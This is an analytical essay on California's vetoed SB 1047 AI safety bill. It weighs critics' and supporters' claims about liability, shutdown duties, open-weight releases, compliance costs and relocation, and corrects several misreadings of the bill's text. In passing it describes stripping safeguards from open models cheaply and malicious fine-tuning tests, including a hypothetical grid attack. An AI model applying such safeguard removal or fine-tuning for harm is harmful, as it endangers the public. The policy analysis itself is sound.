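Lin's argument about money is stronger. He wrote that profit-making companies should not be trusted with decisions that might reduce their profits, and he recalled how OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. Lin said the board acted because the company was heading down a dangerous technological path, but that is disputable, because the board's public explanation was that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Whatever its motive, the board was responsible for putting the public interest first, and it could not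 enforce its decision.

Yet Lin went on to praise an arrangement in which the industry would propose what reasonable care meant and the government would make sure companies did what they had said. If the profit motive distorts a company's decisions, it will also distort the safety plan the company writes. The bill's final text went further than Lin's summary, since it let a court weigh the plan's quality and compare it with competitors' plans. But the comparison would have helped little if every company had been careless in the same way.

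Lin called the objections to the bill serious and thought it would very likely need further amendment. He argued for signing it anyway because opponents would then have every reason to help fix its flaws, whereas a veto would give them the lack of regulation that suited them and leave them little reason to negotiate.

Lin feared that the veto might end regulation, but in September 2025 the legislature passed SB 53. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, it requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. SB 53 did not revive the duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe or the ban on releasing a dangerous model, so the companies kept the position on liability that they had defended in 2024. Lin also expected that companies faced with an imperfect law would help to fix it. The veto made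 that impossible to test, and they might instead have tried to repeal the law.

### "Every possible way"

Paul Lekas, who wrote the other piece in the August pair, runs public policy for the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group. He argued in *Will this California bill to regulate AI protect consumers or gut tech?* that the bill would in effect force developers to anticipate "every possible way" that someone might misuse their models, and to prevent it. He thought this was impossible, particularly because there was no agreed way to measure the risks of frontier models. He predicted that under the bill, developers would hold back useful products and Californians would lose AI tools that protect them from malicious AI.

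Lekas supported some regulation. He wanted lawmakers to target foreseeable harms and people who misuse AI, and he praised state laws on intimate deepfakes and election advertising. He compared SB 1047 to stopping production of a prescription medicine because someone overdosed on it. This was an odd comparison for an opponent of safety testing, because drug makers in the United States must test a new prescription drug and get federal approval before anyone can sell it. Last had cited prescription drugs as one example of the kind of testing he wanted.

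The phrase "every possible way" also overstated the bill's scope. The developer's duty of care concerned critical harms. The bill did not require developers to foresee that someone might use a model to write fake reviews, run a biased policing program or make a vicious deepfake, since such uses need not come close to causing a critical harm.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, addressed how certain developers had to be that their models were safe. Opponents had said that developers would need to "prove", "guarantee" or "certify" that no possible use of a model would end in catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech had rightly called this virtually impossible, but the bill at that time required only "reasonable assurance", which it said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

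CalChamber had somewhat better grounds in April, when it complained that developers could not be certain enough to make the safety determinations the bill described. At that time, the bill still exempted models that a developer had certified as harmless before training. But developers did not have to claim this exemption, and it was gone by the time Lekas wrote.

By the time Ng wrote in late August, the bill's standard was reasonable care. The final text also required the developer's annual statement to assess the risk that following the safety protocol would not be enough to prevent a critical harm, an assessment that would have been pointless if the bill had demanded certainty. Ng was right that no motor manufacturer can guarantee how people will use its motors, but SB 1047 did not require an equivalent guarantee from AI developers.

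Lekas's complaint about missing standards, which Lofgren also made, is more convincing. Ball said it is very hard to know what reasonable care means in practice when models are improving so quickly. Wiener had insisted to Frazier that the language was not ambiguous. He was partly right, because courts apply "reasonable care" to surgeons and truck drivers without much trouble, even though the term is vague everywhere. But a court can ask other surgeons what they would have done, whereas only a handful of companies have ever trained a frontier model.

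To address this, the August amendments required companies to publish their safety protocols and courts to compare each protocol with those of similar developers. Ball, though he criticised the bill, thought the publication rule was a good idea in itself and would help clarify the standard. Brookings judged that the move to "reasonable care" probably gave up some rigour in safety in exchange for a term with centuries of precedent.

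### Could a developer have gone to prison?

Until August 2024, SB 1047 would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which in California means willfully stating something as true while knowing it is false. According to Brookings, the start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the much broader claim that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener correctly replied that neither a good-faith mistake nor a wrong prediction about how a model will perform is perjury.

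A more reasonable worry was that an ambitious prosecutor might threaten a company with a perjury charge. Prosecutors rarely bring such charges and win even fewer, because they have to prove what the accused knew, though this may be little comfort to the executive who signed the certificate.

Wiener removed the criminal penalty. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that the amended bill contained no criminal penalties, and the final text confirms this. Lekas's mention of criminal liability on 8 August was fair, since the penalty was still in the bill, but he did not tell his readers that it applied to lies rather than accidents. Three weeks later, Ng counted the penalty's removal among the changes that had made the bill "less bad".

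### What the bill added to negligence law

Developers could already be liable for negligence before SB 1047 was proposed, and the veto did not change that. Under ordinary American law, people who fail to take reasonable care may have to pay for the foreseeable harm that results. Brookings concluded that the bill largely clarified what this duty meant for frontier models. If so, Ng's objection was partly an objection to negligence law, since makers of motors and computers already owe the public reasonable care. But supporters who reassured companies with the same point then had to explain why California needed the bill.

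One reason is that a negligence suit normally begins after someone has suffered harm, which is too late to prevent a pandemic. The duties in SB 1047 would have begun before training, and the attorney general could have sued over a dangerous violation before it caused harm.

Victims of an AI-assisted attack would also need evidence of what the developer knew and what it did about it, and they would have to get it from outside the company. The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed would have required the developer to keep its full safety protocol and test results for as long as the model was available, plus five years. Those records could have been as useful to a careful developer defending itself as to victims suing a careless one.

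The bill would also have closed some ways of escaping liability. It would have voided contract terms that shifted liability under the bill to users in exchange for access to a model, so a company could not have protected itself with a clause in a download licence. A court could have held all the companies in a related group responsible if they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably and this would have frustrated efforts to recover money from them. But the bill would have given the new power to sue over a dangerous model to the attorney general, not to victims.

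### A $600 million attack

Suppose SB 1047 had become law. In 2026, a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model that also passes the threshold of 10^26 operations, then publishes the model's weights. A stranger downloads them, fine-tunes the model to improve its hacking, and has it attack the power grid, causing $600 million of damage. This is a critical harm under the bill because a model carried out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure and the damage exceeded $500 million (a figure the bill adjusted for inflation).

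The stranger has committed a crime and owes damages under ordinary law, however much he spent on fine-tuning. But he may be impossible to find and is unlikely to have $600 million, so the people who lost money will want to know whether the company is liable too.

If the fine-tuning cost $3 million, the bill does not count the stranger as a "developer" and gives him no duties. His copy falls into the gap in the definition of a derivative, which appeared only in August. The version in the Assembly committee's June analysis counted every copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations as a derivative of the original, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) read it that way in July. Wiener then added the $10 million cost condition to protect small fine-tuners, and the drafters also put it into the definition of a derivative.

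This was probably a mistake. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told readers that the original developer remained responsible for any model fine-tuned for less than $10 million, a rule that makes more sense as policy. The attorney general could still have pursued the developer over its original model. The developer's protocol had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, so it could hardly claim that it had no responsibility to consider fine-tuning.

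If the stranger spent $12 million on fine-tuning, he would still have to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations to become a developer, and $12 million might not buy that many. If the company's $150 million bought exactly 10^26 operations, $12 million at the same price would buy 8 × 10^24, about a quarter of the threshold. For $12 million to reach the threshold, computing would have to be cheap enough for $150 million to buy 3.75 × 10^26 operations.

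| Fine-tuning | Stranger's position under the bill | Company's position under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | Not a developer; no duties | The copy is not a derivative as written, but the original model may have materially enabled the attack |
| $12 million, below 3 × 10^25 operations | Not a developer; no duties | The copy is a derivative, so the duty of care expressly covers it |
| $12 million, above 3 × 10^25 operations | Developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties | The copy is not a derivative, but the company still answers for its own model's part in the attack |

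Even in the last case, the company would have shared responsibility with the stranger. Its protocol would have had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model and cause a critical harm with it. The attorney general could have sued both.

To win, the attorney general would first have had to show that the company broke one of its duties. The $600 million of damage would not prove this by itself, because even a careful company's model could cause harm. A court would weigh the bill's four factors for reasonable care. The attorney general would probably argue that the company tested the model only as released and ignored how others could modify it. Brookings reported that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so the company could not easily claim that it was unaware of the risk.

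For a fine, the attorney general would also have had to show that the breach caused the damage. Filing an annual statement late, for example, would not have caused a blackout. The company's conduct must also have caused or materially enabled the attack. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same harm anyway. Ball thought that nobody knew what "materially enabled" meant. A court could easily be divided over, for instance, an attacker who would have managed without the model, but only after two years of work instead of two weeks.

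If the attorney general proved all this, the bill would have allowed a fine of up to 10 percent of the computing cost ($15 million) for a first violation and 30 percent ($45 million) for a later one. If the stranger counted as a developer and a court considered only his fine-tuning costs, his first fine could have been at most $1.2 million.

Damages could have been far larger than any fine. The losses in this example are 40 times the developer's maximum first fine, and the bill let the attorney general recover "monetary damages", and punitive damages if the developer's conduct was bad enough. The bill did not specify whose losses the attorney general could claim, or how much a developer should pay when a criminal was also responsible for the harm. The power company and its customers could also have sued for negligence under existing law, but they would have had to prove their own case.

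Supporters sometimes overstated the threshold for a fine. In the Los Angeles Times, Last wrote that the attorney general could sue when AI caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and Mowshowitz wrote that fines required a critical harm. Under the final text, property damage of any size was enough if a violation had caused it. If the attack on the grid had done only $400 million in damage, the company could still have been fined, provided it had failed to take reasonable care against something worse.

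## Would the bill have harmed open-source and university research?

A company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, but SB 1047 might still have held it responsible for what other people did with them. Critics thought companies would respond by no longer publishing weights, and that students, university laboratories and small firms would then lose access to new models, because they mostly work with models that others paid to train.

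Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, argued that the bill would harm open-source and university research in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm…*, which Fortune published on 6 August 2024. Bengio replied in the same magazine on 15 August, in *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. Both addressed the bill's 3 July text. Bengio's reply went online in the morning, and Wiener announced his last big round of changes the same day.

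### Li's claims and Bengio's answers

Li called the bill well-meaning but expected it to hurt the public sector, academia and "little tech", which she said were already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. She said she favoured AI legislation in general and offered to help Wiener write a better bill, but she did not say what it should require of a company whose model might help someone build a weapon.

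Bengio called SB 1047 a "bare minimum". He liked that it let companies assess their own risks and design their own tests, but in the next paragraph he wrote that corporations must not "grade their own homework". These statements are consistent only if someone else checks the companies' assessments and tests. The bill provided for this through outside audits and by letting the attorney general sue, but Bengio mentioned neither.

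| Li's claim | Bengio's answer | The bill when they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer is liable along with whoever misuses the model, and nobody can predict every use | No direct answer; he notes that cars, appliances and houses must already meet safety rules | A developer was liable only for breaking its own duties, which concerned critical harms |
| Every model above the threshold needs a "kill switch", so people will fear losing the programs they build on | The duty applies only to models under the developer's control | Clear for copies and modified versions, unclear for the "covered model" itself |
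| Universities will lose access to the open models that students learn from | No answer | No duties for people who download and study a model |
| The threshold is arbitrary: a certain amount of computing power "or" $100 million | The $100 million figure spares start-ups and smaller companies | A newly trained model had to exceed both figures |
| The bill ignores bias and deepfakes | No answer | True, though other California bills that year dealt with deepfakes and automated decisions |

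Li was partly right about liability. A developer could have been sued over a crime someone else committed with its model, but only if it had neglected its own duties.

Bengio's silence on deepfakes is odd, because his main example of the dangers of openness was an open-source model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but the model had already been released and, as he wrote, "we can never go back". The example is good evidence that a release is irreversible, but it doesn't support SB 1047, which would not have covered that model or that harm. If anything, it supports Li's view that lawmakers should deal with what people were already doing with AI.

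The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, replied to Li in an open letter. He wrote that the bill did not require anyone to predict every use of a model and that it concerned a short list of catastrophes. A company that can spend $100 million on training, he added, is "not exactly 'little-tech.'" He also complained that Li had proposed nothing concrete to prevent those catastrophes, and said he would support SB 1047 until someone offered a serious alternative.

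Marcus was right about the list of harms, but he made the bill sound milder than it was when he wrote that developers had only to implement "reasonable safeguards". He left out the ban on releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. For a company that publishes weights, that ban matters more than the shutdown duty.

### Could anyone have switched off a downloaded copy?

A model's weights are a file. Anyone who has a copy can run it on their own computer without any connection to the company that made it, and can edit it to remove any off switch the company built in. A law could order the company to shut down such a copy, but the company would have no way to do so.

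If the shutdown duty had applied to downloaded copies, companies could not have complied and would have had to stop publishing the weights of covered models. Nobody's programs would have disappeared, so Li was wrong to argue that coders would hesitate to build on programs that might be "deleted." But the result she feared, less open development, would have been the same.

The wording of the duty changed several times. The 5 June text, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced with its amendments marked, defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all copies and derivatives on any machine in the possession of the developer "or a person that operates a computing cluster". That was broad. A laboratory that ran a downloaded model on rented cloud machines was using someone else's cluster, so its copy could fall under the definition. (Brookings says that versions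 before 20 June "unambiguously" required the developer to control the model, which does not fit this clause.)

The 5 June text included an exception meant to protect open models. It covered access under licences that the parties had not negotiated separately, such as the standard licence that comes with a download. The exception did not use the words "open source", and CalChamber fairly complained that it was unnecessarily hard to interpret. The committee's analysis quotes the exception in full.

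In June, the committee rewrote the definition of a full shutdown to mean stopping a covered model, its training, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The committee explained that a company could now build the off switch into its own hardware instead of the model, and that downloaded models would not contain one. Wiener accepted the changes at the hearing and said it was "incredibly important" to foster innovation, "including in the open-source space", according to a CalMatters transcript.

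That was still the wording, as far as Brookings reports, when Li's article appeared seven weeks later. The condition "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, not to the covered model itself, so a nervous reader could conclude that the duty applied to the model wherever it was used. Brookings therefore described Li's claim as "more ambiguous" than the other errors it examined, rather than as a plain misrepresentation. Foley & Lardner's July summary for clients did not make the limit obvious either. It listed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" and mentioned the developer's control only in connection with reporting incidents.

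Still, Li's reading was probably wrong even then. The same text counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative. If "a covered model" had also included every copy on a stranger's computer, the condition that derivatives be "controlled by a developer" would have had no effect on those copies, and courts try to avoid readings that make a statute's words pointless. A judge could also have consulted the committee's explanation. Bengio was right about what the drafters intended, but he wrote as if the text were already as clear as it became soon afterward, when the final amendments put "controlled by a developer" after "a covered model" as well.

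On 19 August, the day the clearer text appeared, THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) still quoted an objection that the bill required a shutdown control over models of 10^26 operations "or similar performance" and over all their derivatives. The bill had dropped the "similar performance" test by 5 June, so the objection was to the spring version.

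The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed contained one shutdown duty that could have affected copies of a model that other people had downloaded. It fell on companies that rent out large computing clusters, not on the model's developer, and it covered customers who were running a model as well as those training one. But it applied only to customers who used enough computing to train a covered model, and a university group renting a few dozen processors to study a downloaded model would have used far less.

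Li's fear of losing access applies more to closed models than to open ones. A researcher who uses a model through a company's website depends on a copy the company controls. SB 1047 would have required the company to be able to shut that copy down, which the company could do even without the bill. Researchers worried about this have good reason to prefer a downloaded model, and the shutdown requirement would not have covered downloaded copies.

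### Students, start-ups and the $100 million line

Few universities or start-ups would have had any duties under the bill. Li conceded that academic models fell below the threshold, and the Assembly committee estimated that every commercial model of the time did too.

Fine-tuning, which is how most small developers adapt a large model, had its own threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, reaching that threshold costs $30 million, and a student who spends $3,000 gets one ten-thousandth of the way there. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, nevertheless claimed that it applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings attributed this claim to a misreading of the word "developer". The claim had some basis, because the fine-tuning threshold originally counted only operations, so falling prices would have brought it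 within reach of smaller companies. Wiener addressed that problem in August by adding a $10 million cost condition.

Earlier versions of the bill had been worse for the original developer. According to Brookings, the 16 May text let one company alter another's model indefinitely without taking over responsibility for it. The 5 June text shifted responsibility to the second company once its fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the computing power that went into the original model, and the June committee replaced that percentage with the fixed number of operations. Li's complaint that the bill held the original developer liable for later misuse therefore described the May version much more accurately than the August one.

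She also wrote that academia would come under the bill if governments gave universities the money to train models as large as those of the technology companies. This is true of private universities such as her own, but state universities would have had a good argument that they were exempt. Only a "person" could be a developer, and the definition of that word listed various private bodies and ended with "any other nongovernmental organization". Still, it is hard to see why a model capable of critical harm should be exempt from testing because a university trained it, and a laboratory with $100 million to spend on one training run could afford an auditor.

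Li called for more public investment in AI without mentioning CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 1047 proposed. She may have thought it not worth discussing because the bill did not fund it, but it was meant to address the shortage of computing power she described. The June version of the bill would also have set up an advisory committee on open-source AI, whose tasks included advising the legislature on tax credits for open models too small for the bill to cover.

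Mowshowitz told readers who stayed below the thresholds and did not rent out large clusters that the law "does not apply to you, at all", apart from some whistleblower protections. He was right about their legal duties, but the bill could still have harmed them indirectly by affecting the companies they rely on. Li's students, for example, do not train frontier models but depend on companies that train them and give the weights away.

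The most important of these companies was Meta. It released Llama 3 in April 2024, and by mid-August people had downloaded it 20 million times, the company told the Los Angeles Times. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote to lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Meta was not neutral, but its letter deserves some weight as evidence of its own plans, because nobody else could release a Meta model if Meta decided that releasing it was too risky.

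The bill would not have restricted the open models already published. None had reached 10^26 operations, as even the critic quoted by THE Journal admitted. That critic feared that open AI would stay frozen where it stood in 2024. Such a freeze would still have left researchers plenty to study, because much academic work on how models learn and represent things does not need the largest models, which many laboratories lack the hardware to run. It would have most hurt people who study what the most powerful models can do, including their dangers, and small firms that use a large open model to train a cheaper one. The harm would have grown every year as closed models moved ahead.

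### Weights that nobody can recall

The August amendment settled the argument about the kill switch but left a larger problem in place. In the final text, the words "controlled by the developer" also limited which derivatives the duties on cybersecurity and incident reports covered. They did not appear in the duty to take reasonable care that "the covered model and covered model derivatives" would not cause a critical harm, or in the ban on releasing a model when it or a derivative posed an unreasonable risk. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, written by supporters, correctly said that there was no shutdown requirement for open weights outside the developer's control, but a company deciding whether to publish its weights would have worried more about the reasonable-care duty and the release ban.

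Two companies might release equally capable models, one through its own website and the other as a download. If researchers find six months later that both models can be prompted to give real help with a pathogen, the first company can change its filters the same evening, close the accounts of suspicious users or withdraw the model. The second can do little more than publish a warning, because it doesn't control the downloaded copies. It therefore has to take precautions before release, and a court judging whether its care was reasonable would expect it to have considered what others would do to the weights.

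The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across the range of fine-tuning the bill covered, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." It cited leaked specifications, which it warned might be unreliable, that said OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 100 examples can be enough to change a model's behaviour, and they come to roughly 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million. At the other extreme, the bill made the original developer responsible for derivatives fine-tuned with almost a third of the computing power needed to train a covered model.

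The bill never required a "guarantee," but the range was real. The committee tried to address it by letting a state agency adjust the fine-tuning threshold from 2027. A lower threshold would have shifted responsibility from the original developer to smaller companies downstream, which was not what the open-source community wanted. The $10 million condition then limited how far the agency could go, because the agency had no power to change dollar amounts. The August text left a gap for cheaply fine-tuned copies, but this was probably a drafting error, and a cautious company would not have relied on it when deciding whether to release a model.

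A company that gives a model away earns little or nothing from each download. It may still benefit, for instance by weakening a competitor or attracting engineers, but no customer is paying it to take on the risk of a lawsuit. Even a small chance of very large damages could persuade it not to release the model. A company that sells access can raise its prices, buy more insurance and watch for misuse.

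The risk would have been greatest for the first developer to publish weights at a new level of ability. Later developers would have been somewhat safer, because if an attacker could just as well have used another open model of similar power, the attorney general would have struggled to show that the release materially enabled the harm. Brookings accepted that the bill could make open release harder if a jury found it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions, but thought this effect mattered only to the extent that the bill demanded more than negligence law already did.

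The bill did, however, demand more than existing law, which has no general ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk and does not give the attorney general an auditor's report to read before deciding whether to sue. In *All Eyes on Sacramento*, Kohler (2024) summarized Wiener's view that the bill encouraged companies to reduce risks at the source without unduly burdening those who build on open models. Such encouragement works by making companies think harder before they release a model, and some will decide not to.

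The bill would have done its job if it had led a company to withhold a model that would have helped someone attack the power grid. But if a company had withheld a harmless model because its lawyers couldn't tell the difference, the public would have lost the model without becoming any safer. Li wrote as though every withheld model would be harmless, while Bengio mostly had dangerous ones in mind. With the tests available in 2024, which Lofgren had rightly called immature, companies would have withheld some of both, though no one knew in what proportions.

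### Who should decide what gets released?

Bengio described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source but denied that it was an end in itself, good "no matter the circumstances". He wrote that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would take more than adding "illegal activity" to the uses forbidden by the terms of service. He called the question complex and wanted a democratic process to weigh the risks and benefits, rather than leaving the decision to "whichever AI company is most reckless or overconfident".

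That last phrase contains his best argument. Suppose five companies have each trained a model that might help people make weapons, and four decide that publishing the weights would be too dangerous. If the fifth disagrees and publishes, everyone can download such a model, and the other four companies' caution has achieved very little. When the decision is voluntary, the outcome depends on the company that worries least. This would be true even if all five were honest and well informed, because whichever one underestimated the danger would publish. A common rule is the obvious remedy, at least for companies it can be applied to.

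Li could have replied that openness is also a check on those companies. The Assembly committee's analysis notes that independent experts cannot examine the inner workings of closed models, while anyone can inspect or alter an open one. If SB 1047 had led companies to keep their most powerful models closed, fewer outsiders could have tested the companies' claims about them. The bill's audits and published protocols would have partly made up for this, but an auditor whom a company hires to check its compliance with the law is a poor substitute for thousands of researchers looking for problems nobody thought to ask about.

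The bill was also a less direct form of democratic control than Bengio suggested. The legislature would have banned the release of models with an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but each company would have first decided whether its own model met that standard, and a judge might have reviewed the decision later. The final text would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community and two for academics. The board would have approved regulations, such as changes to the computing thresholds, but would have had no say over individual releases. In most safety law, legislators likewise set a standard and leave others to apply it. That is still better than having no standard, but it would not have given the public a vote on whether to release any particular model.

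The process Bengio asked for also went against him. The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, and an elected governor vetoed it.

### What later releases can and cannot show

Because SB 1047 was vetoed, nobody can observe how companies would have behaved under it. SB 53, the law California passed in its place, is a poor test because it lacks both the duty of care and the ban on releasing dangerous models. A large enough company that publishes weights under SB 53 must disclose more about its safety practices, but it faces none of the new liability that was expected to deter it from doing so. Li could therefore still have been right about the stricter bill even if open releases continue. If they become rarer, the law may not be the cause, since a company may prefer to sell access to its best model.

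Europe offers somewhat better evidence that legal risk can affect open release. Meta's licence for Llama 4, published in April 2025, did not grant people living in the European Union or companies based there the right to use the models. When Meta announced a similar restriction the year before, it blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation. It objected mainly to data protection rules, which have little to do with catastrophes, and it published the weights everywhere else. But these restrictions make it harder to dismiss Meta's warnings to California as a bluff.

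OpenAI's experience that summer suggests otherwise. In August 2025, it released gpt-oss-120b, its first large open-weight language model in more than five years, after postponing it to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the delay was needed because weights cannot be pulled back once they are out. In testing, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even the altered versions stayed below the "High" level in its own safety policy.

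OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b for malicious fine-tuning was close to what SB 1047 would have required, and OpenAI did it voluntarily and still released the model. This suggests that a company can test for malicious fine-tuning well enough to reach a decision, which the Assembly committee had doubted. But gpt-oss-120b was far too small for the bill to cover, and the result was reassuring. Deciding whether to release a model would be harder for a company that ran the same test on one above the bill's threshold and found that a determined outsider could make it dangerous.

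## Would it have cost California its industry, and was it a matter for Washington?

On 21 August 2024, a year before it released gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI wrote to Wiener to oppose SB 1047, which would have made such tests compulsory for the largest models. OpenAI (2024) warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, and argued that Washington should set the rules for frontier models. It did not object to testing.

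Opponents of the bill made four economic predictions: compliance would be expensive, companies would leave, China would gain, and start-ups would suffer most. Op-eds tended to combine these predictions, but they need different evidence. For example, a law can cost companies a lot of money without driving any of them out of the state.

### What compliance would have cost

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave one of the most alarming descriptions of the burden. In *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation*, it described a system "requiring permission from the state at every turn", run by a Frontier Model Division funded by fees on developers. It said companies that guessed wrong about their models' safety would risk perjury charges and fines of up to 30 percent of the model's development cost.

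Much of this criticism was out of date by the time the legislature voted. The August amendments had removed the division and the perjury penalty from the bill, and the final text contains no fee on developers. Some of the criticism was also mistaken. Developers had to file documents about their models, but they did not need a licence to train or release one. The R Street Institute wrote that the division could use the "kill switch" at its sole discretion, but the bill required the developer to have that ability. The 30 percent ceiling applied only to repeat violations.

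Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, wrote after the bill had passed, and his objection is harder to dismiss. Rinehart (2024), in *California’s SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, argued that "reasonable care" could demand almost unlimited spending. He quoted a blog commenter who had applied the Hand formula, a rule of thumb from American negligence law. Under the formula, a company must take a precaution if its cost (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

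B < P × L

The commenter put the loss from an AI catastrophe at $100 trillion and its probability at 10 percent. The expected loss is then $10 trillion, so the law would seem to require any precaution that costs less.

But this calculation treats each precaution as if it removed the whole risk. A test that lowers the probability from 10 percent to 9.999 percent is worth 0.00001 × $100 trillion, or $1 billion. That is still a large sum, so Rinehart's worry holds if a court accepts the end of the world as the loss to be avoided. The commenter doubted that any court would face that case, since nobody would be left to sue. For a harm of $500 million, the bill's threshold, a precaution that lowers the risk by one percentage point is worth $5 million. The comparison with competitors' protocols would also have tied the standard to industry practice.

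Supporters answered that the industry had already promised to do most of what the bill required. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In May 2024, those four and 12 others made further commitments at a summit in Seoul.

| Step in the final bill | What the companies had promised | What the bill added |
|---|---|---|
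| Test for catastrophic risks before release | Internal and outside testing (2023) | Records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests |
| Protect the model's weights | Safeguards for unreleased weights (2023) | A legal duty that starts before training |
| Publish a safety plan | Yes, by February 2025 (Seoul) | The attorney general can demand the unredacted plan |
| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | Yes, by the company's own threshold (Seoul) | A court can overrule the company |
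| Report safety incidents | A general promise to share information about risks (2023) | A report to the attorney general within 72 hours |
| Be able to shut the model down | No specific promise | The ability must exist before training starts |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | No | Published audit reports from 2026 |
| Protect whistleblowers | No | Legal protection and an anonymous reporting channel |

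On this comparison, the companies had already agreed to test and secure their models, which takes the most skilled labour. The new steps were mostly administrative. If they had cost a company $5 million a year, they would have added 5 percent to the cost of the smallest training run the bill covered, and half a percent to the cost of a $1 billion run. The larger expense would have come from legal risk, which some journalists understated. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger…*, reported penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation, but the bill set that limit for auditors and the operators of computing clusters. A developer could have been fined $10 million.

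In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lawrence Lessig (2024) described SB 1047 as a "protocol bill" that required a handful of companies to adopt safety procedures but left the contents to them. Every company that trained models of this size would claim to have such procedures already, he wrote, so the companies must have feared the audits and whistleblowers that would show whether they followed their own procedures. He concluded from the industry's reaction that the companies wanted safety to remain optional.

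Lessig was right that the companies' objection was to enforcement, but that does not prove they meant to break their promises. A company that intends to keep a promise may still not want a jury to decide, years later and after a disaster, whether it did. It may also want to change its methods as the science improves. The better evidence for Lessig's view is how companies behaved when nobody could enforce their promises. In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a full safety report. Google denied it.

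Lessig also corrected a claim by members of Congress that companies would have to follow federal guidance that did not exist yet. The bill only required companies to consider such guidance. But like Marcus, he overlooked the release ban when he wrote that nothing in the bill would "restrict access" to models.

The bill would have made people much safer only if some companies were cutting corners, and those companies would have had to spend money to comply. Supporters therefore could not fully claim both that it would cost companies little and that it would make a difference. Wiener told reporters that the bill was "not going to in any way impede innovation", which was too strong, because a company that has to test a model properly may release it later.

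### Would companies have left?

OpenAI's letter repeated a warning from Lofgren that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California". Vinod Khosla, a venture investor who co-founded Sun Microsystems and backed OpenAI early, predicted the same in a syndicated op-ed, Government Technology's *Calif. AI Bill Misunderstands Path of Progress*. His own green cement projects had moved from California to Utah to escape regulation.

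Wiener called this a "tired argument". In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), he pointed out that the bill applied to companies doing business in California, wherever they had their headquarters, so a company could not avoid it by moving. This is a good reply to the cement example, because a cement plant that moves to Utah no longer has to obey California's environmental rules, while a software company that moves there still has to obey California's rules for what it sells to Californians.

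However, the bill defined a developer as a person who trains a covered model. The definition did not say where, and it did not include the words "doing business in California". California's 2018 privacy law, which Wiener cited as his precedent, expressly covers certain companies that do business in the state. Without such a clause, a court would have had to decide how far SB 1047 reached. It would almost certainly have applied the bill to models offered to Californians. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. It is less clear that California could have told a company in Nevada what to do before training a model it had not yet offered to anyone.

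Lofgren also raised the possibility that companies would stay in California but not release their models there. A company can block customers in one state, and some have withheld AI products from Europe. But California is home to about one in nine Americans and many of the industry's best customers. The bill also covered a company's own use of a model for anything beyond training and testing, so a San Francisco company trying to avoid the bill this way would have had to keep its own staff from using the model for other work.

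California's privacy law is the best precedent for what would have happened. An economic assessment prepared for the state's attorney general in 2019 estimated that businesses would initially spend up to $55 billion to comply, and the technology industry stayed. OpenAI and Anthropic also stayed in San Francisco after Newsom signed SB 53, although that law requires much less of them than SB 1047 would have. Some well-known companies have left California, usually citing taxes, housing costs or politics. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX to Texas, and a month later he endorsed SB 1047.

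California could still lose its industry more slowly, if companies kept their headquarters there but built their next laboratories elsewhere. Neither Khosla nor OpenAI offered evidence that the bill would cause this, and Sunny Gandhi, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, had a plausible reason to doubt it. In *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt innovation*, published in CalMatters, he argued that a start-up has a much better chance of great success in Silicon Valley than anywhere else in the country. Investors and engineers are there because each group attracts the other, and compliance costs of a few million dollars are small compared with that advantage.

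### The race with China

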